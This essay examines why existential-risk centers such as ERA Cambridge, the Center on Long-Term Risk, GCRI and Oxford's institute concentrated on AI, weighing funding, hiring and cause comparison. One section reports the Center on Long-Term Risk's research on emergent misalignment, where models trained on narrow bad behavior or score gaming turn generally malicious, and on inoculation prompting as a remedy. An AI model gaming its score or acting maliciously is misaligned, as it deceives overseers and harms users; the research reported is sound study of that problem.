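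ERA's track record was also weak evidence. Moritz recalled that the AI fellows had been more senior on average, some with years of work experience, and that there had been many more of them. If two thirds of all fellows had worked on AI, four of six success stories should be about AI even if every subject did equally well. Only seven fellows had worked on climate, five of them in the previous summer. The broad program had also been supplying people to AI. Among the 2022 fellows in one non-AI subject, 75 percent had since taken jobs or received doctoral offers related to existential risk from AI.

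The climate manager was fairly persuaded by one argument for the switch, that junior people could get jobs in AI safety much more easily than jobs aimed at existential risk in some other fields, so training them was less likely to go to waste. But more jobs also attract more applicants, and the manager knew of a few people who had found similar roles even though ERA had turned them down. Fellows in other subjects had often come from further outside the field, so the fellowship may have changed their careers more, though less predictably. On balance, the manager leaned slightly toward ERA's decision but wasn't sure of it.

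Funding explains the change less well than one might expect. Open Philanthropy's *Existential Risks Alliance Cambridge Fellowship* records £661,720 for the broad version of the program, and Longterm Wiki's *Existential Risk Alliance*, a copy of grant data, gives £611,738 from the same donor for the version devoted to AI. The later grant was about 8 percent smaller, so ERA did not make the change to get a larger one. ERA had received about $1.75 million from Open Philanthropy by December 2023, according to the EA Forum's *Existential Risk Alliance*, and a program with one dominant donor has good reason to anticipate what that donor will like. Concern about future grants may therefore have influenced ERA, though nothing in its reply suggests this.

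ERA did not answer the objections in that thread, and it has kept to AI since. *Apply to the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship 2027* (Reuben, 2026) lists three tracks: AI governance, technical AI governance and technical AI safety. But some biology has returned through an additional fellowship on AI and biosecurity, which ERA ran in the summer of 2026. One of ERA's research managers is an immunologist who also studies mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules. Mirror life would be a danger even without AI. If ERA wants to draw on Cambridge's other strengths while describing itself as an AI program, it would probably do so in this way.

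### Worst-case suffering and the labs

The Center on Long-Term Risk has always had a narrow mandate. It studies s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an enormous scale, and mostly those that could arise from conflict between powerful AI systems. When AI safety grew, the center had no work on other catastrophes to return to, so it had to choose how much its research should overlap with the rest of the field.

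In its *2025 Plans*, the Center on Long-Term Risk reasons that many promising technical ways to reduce s-risks depend on the frontier labs, the government AI institutes and the AI safety community, so it chose to move closer to them. Most of its research would be language-model experiments that outsiders could easily understand and that would build its expertise and reputation. Its work on strategy would continue as the smaller part. One candidate project was to build AI assistants for strategic and conceptual research. The center thought these would be "more neglected" than AI engineers, which it expected companies to build well without its help.

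The plan partly worked. The center had helped discover emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior starts to act maliciously in general. In 2025 it helped show that this can also happen when the training examples show only a model gaming its score, or even no misbehavior at all. OpenAI and Anthropic followed up on this research, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk. The center also led work on inoculation prompting, which means adding explicit requests for the bad behavior to the training prompts so that the model does not learn it as a general habit.

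That is about as much attention from the labs as a small group can hope for. But the center describes some of Anthropic's work on inoculation prompting as "concurrent", meaning that Anthropic was studying the idea at about the same time, so the center may have brought the result forward by only a few months. Its earlier contribution to research on emergent misalignment looks more valuable, because the labs were building on something it had helped to find.

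The projects that best fit a comparative advantage are those the labs have less reason to start. One tests whether training a model on zero-sum games makes it behave spitefully in other settings. Another concerns "safe Pareto improvements", changes to how AI systems bargain that leave no side worse off than it would otherwise have been, whatever the outcome. In 2026 the center planned to turn these ideas into specific requests to AI companies. This work is easier for the center than for a lab because the center has spent years thinking about conflict between AI systems, while a lab would have to take people off work on its own products.

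Its hiring plans lean the other way, toward one to three new people for experiments on language models and one for strategy. That may be the right choice if the center needs experiments to be taken seriously, but not if they slowly become the whole program. The center has also had trouble growing. It wanted to hire three researchers in 2025, but its review of the year lists one. Its executive director stepped down in January and its research director left in August. The summer fellowship drew a record number of applications, but the center took only four people, partly to keep the quality of mentoring high. It was asking donors for $400,000 for 2026.

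### Where money chose the subject

Funding shaped the program of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small American think tank founded in 2011 to work on all such risks. According to GCRI's *2021 Annual Report*, its research that year "concentrated heavily on AI" because of funding from the donor Gordon Irlam. All nine of its 2021 publications were on AI. GCRI announced that Irlam gave another $200,000 for AI projects in 2022, after similar gifts for each of the previous three years.

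Some of GCRI's money was not tied to a subject. GCRI's *January Newsletter* (2021) reports $209,000 from Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, for general support, slightly more than Irlam's gift for 2022. GCRI could presumably have spent some of this money on papers about nuclear war, so donor wishes explain its concentration on AI but did not quite require it.

The AI money also changed what GCRI was good at. With Irlam's support, its research director, Tony Barrett, began advising the American standards agency NIST in early 2021, as NIST prepared guidance on managing AI risks. He did well enough to attract further funding for the same work through two groups in Berkeley. GCRI arguably had no particular advantage in AI standards until a donor funded this work. Centers that cite their expertise as the reason for working on AI may owe that expertise to earlier grants, though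 it is still real.

In 2022 GCRI had a core team of five. By the end of 2024, after Barrett had left for the Department of Homeland Security, only the executive director, Seth Baum, remained. In his letter in GCRI's *2024 Annual Report* (2024), Baum blames a "siloed environment" that was more interested in work on specific risks than in GCRI's attempt to cover all of them. He also takes full responsibility and says GCRI could have done a lot differently. GCRI considered disbanding. Two of its five publications in 2024 were on AI, and two others were on the origin of Covid-19 and the catastrophic potential of climate change, so the program became broader again as the team shrank.

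Baum still sees a role for an independent institute that compares the risks with each other. He warns that work on one risk can increase another. For example, more laboratories for dangerous viruses might help with natural outbreaks but also create more places where an accident could start one. The argument is sensible, but GCRI's history suggests that a center may struggle to sustain itself on it. Baum still listed himself as GCRI's executive director in July 2026, and his website includes climate change, nuclear war and runaway AI among the subjects of his career.

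Oxford's institute agreed early on to work "where our marginal benefit was greatest" and leave some worthy topics to others, but for years it could follow this rule only part of the time. It had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and a European Union grant paid for research on the ethics of enhancing human abilities. Sandberg quotes a colleague's complaint that the institute had to "chase academic funding pots", do less relevant work to win them, and then risk looking unfocused to the private donors who might have freed it from needing those grants. Between 2005 and 2016, a fifth of its money came from the insurer Amlin for a study of the risk that insurers using the same models will fail together. Sandberg calls the subject useful but "not a natural fit".

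The institute turned to AI before the large AI grants arrived. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book. The institute held its first AI conference in January 2011 and hired technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, and funding rose substantially only after that. The institute therefore seems to have chosen AI because it judged the subject important and neglected, which is the reason it gives. Enhancement stopped being a priority around 2010 for the same reason, although academics and the public were still interested in it.

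The institute described its approach as finding an overlooked topic, showing that progress was possible, attracting good people, and then leaving the field to others and starting on another. By that standard it should have been handing AI safety to others by 2023. Its largest AI team left in 2021 and became the Centre for the Governance of AI, but it did so to escape the faculty's restrictions. The hiring freeze had begun the year before, so the institute never had to decide, while it had money and posts to fill, whether its work on AI was still needed. A late program on whether digital minds could have moral standing suggests it was already looking for its next topic, though still within AI. Sandberg concludes, among other lessons, that long-term funding with fewer restrictions on its topic is worth more than a large sum.

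### If comparison stops

Some effective altruists worry that their movement has stopped asking which problem the next person should work on. In 2025, 80,000 Hours, whose framework had taught many of them how to compare problems, shifted its strategy toward artificial general intelligence. These effective altruists fear that people will treat the choice of AI as settled, judge every career by whether it leads to work on AI, and forget how to tell if another problem has become more important.

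*Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, a forum post from the early period of government interest, includes diagrams of the effective altruism movement and its causes that, for simplicity, leave out every long-term risk except AI. A commenter asked why volcanoes, nuclear war and pandemics were missing, then noticed the footnote explaining why. Despite the omission, the post favors AI safety growing into a separate field so that effective altruism can keep its other interests.

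Another commenter in that discussion compared effective altruism to a university, where people learn about the options, choose one and leave, and nobody thinks the university has failed. On this view, it is fine for AI safety to separate from effective altruism, as long as some people stay to study the options for newcomers. Another comment said that people who are struggling to find work see that the money is in AI and switch "out of necessity instead of conviction". If enough people do this, the number working in AI is no longer evidence that anyone compared it with other causes.

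Most centers can't be sure enough of AI's importance to stop comparing it with the alternatives. Comparison takes time, and a person who is sure that AI is a hundred times more important will learn little from more of it, but few centers have grounds for that much confidence. Suppose a center expects to give a five-year post to AI and could first spend two weeks of one person's time on the alternatives. If there is a one-in-ten chance of finding a post that is 50% more valuable, the expected gain from those two weeks is equal to 13 weeks of work on AI.

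The answer can also go out of date quickly. With a weight of 10 on AI, a year of AI work at the example's small center was worth about 17 times a year of its biosecurity work when AI safety received $0.3 billion. At $2 billion, the ratio is 2.5. A director who settled the question in 2022 and never revisited it would still have the right answer, but would be far too confident in it and would not notice when it became wrong.

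An organization that specializes also loses the means to check whether it chose the right field. When ERA had both AI and climate fellows, it could compare them, however imperfectly. Now it has only AI fellows and can't find out whether a climate or nuclear researcher would have gained more from the same summer fellowship. The Cambridge and Chicago centers still see students and projects in several fields each year. They could record what became of them, and of the good applicants they rejected, and publish the results by field. Few other organizations could collect this data, and it would take only a small part of one person's time at each center.
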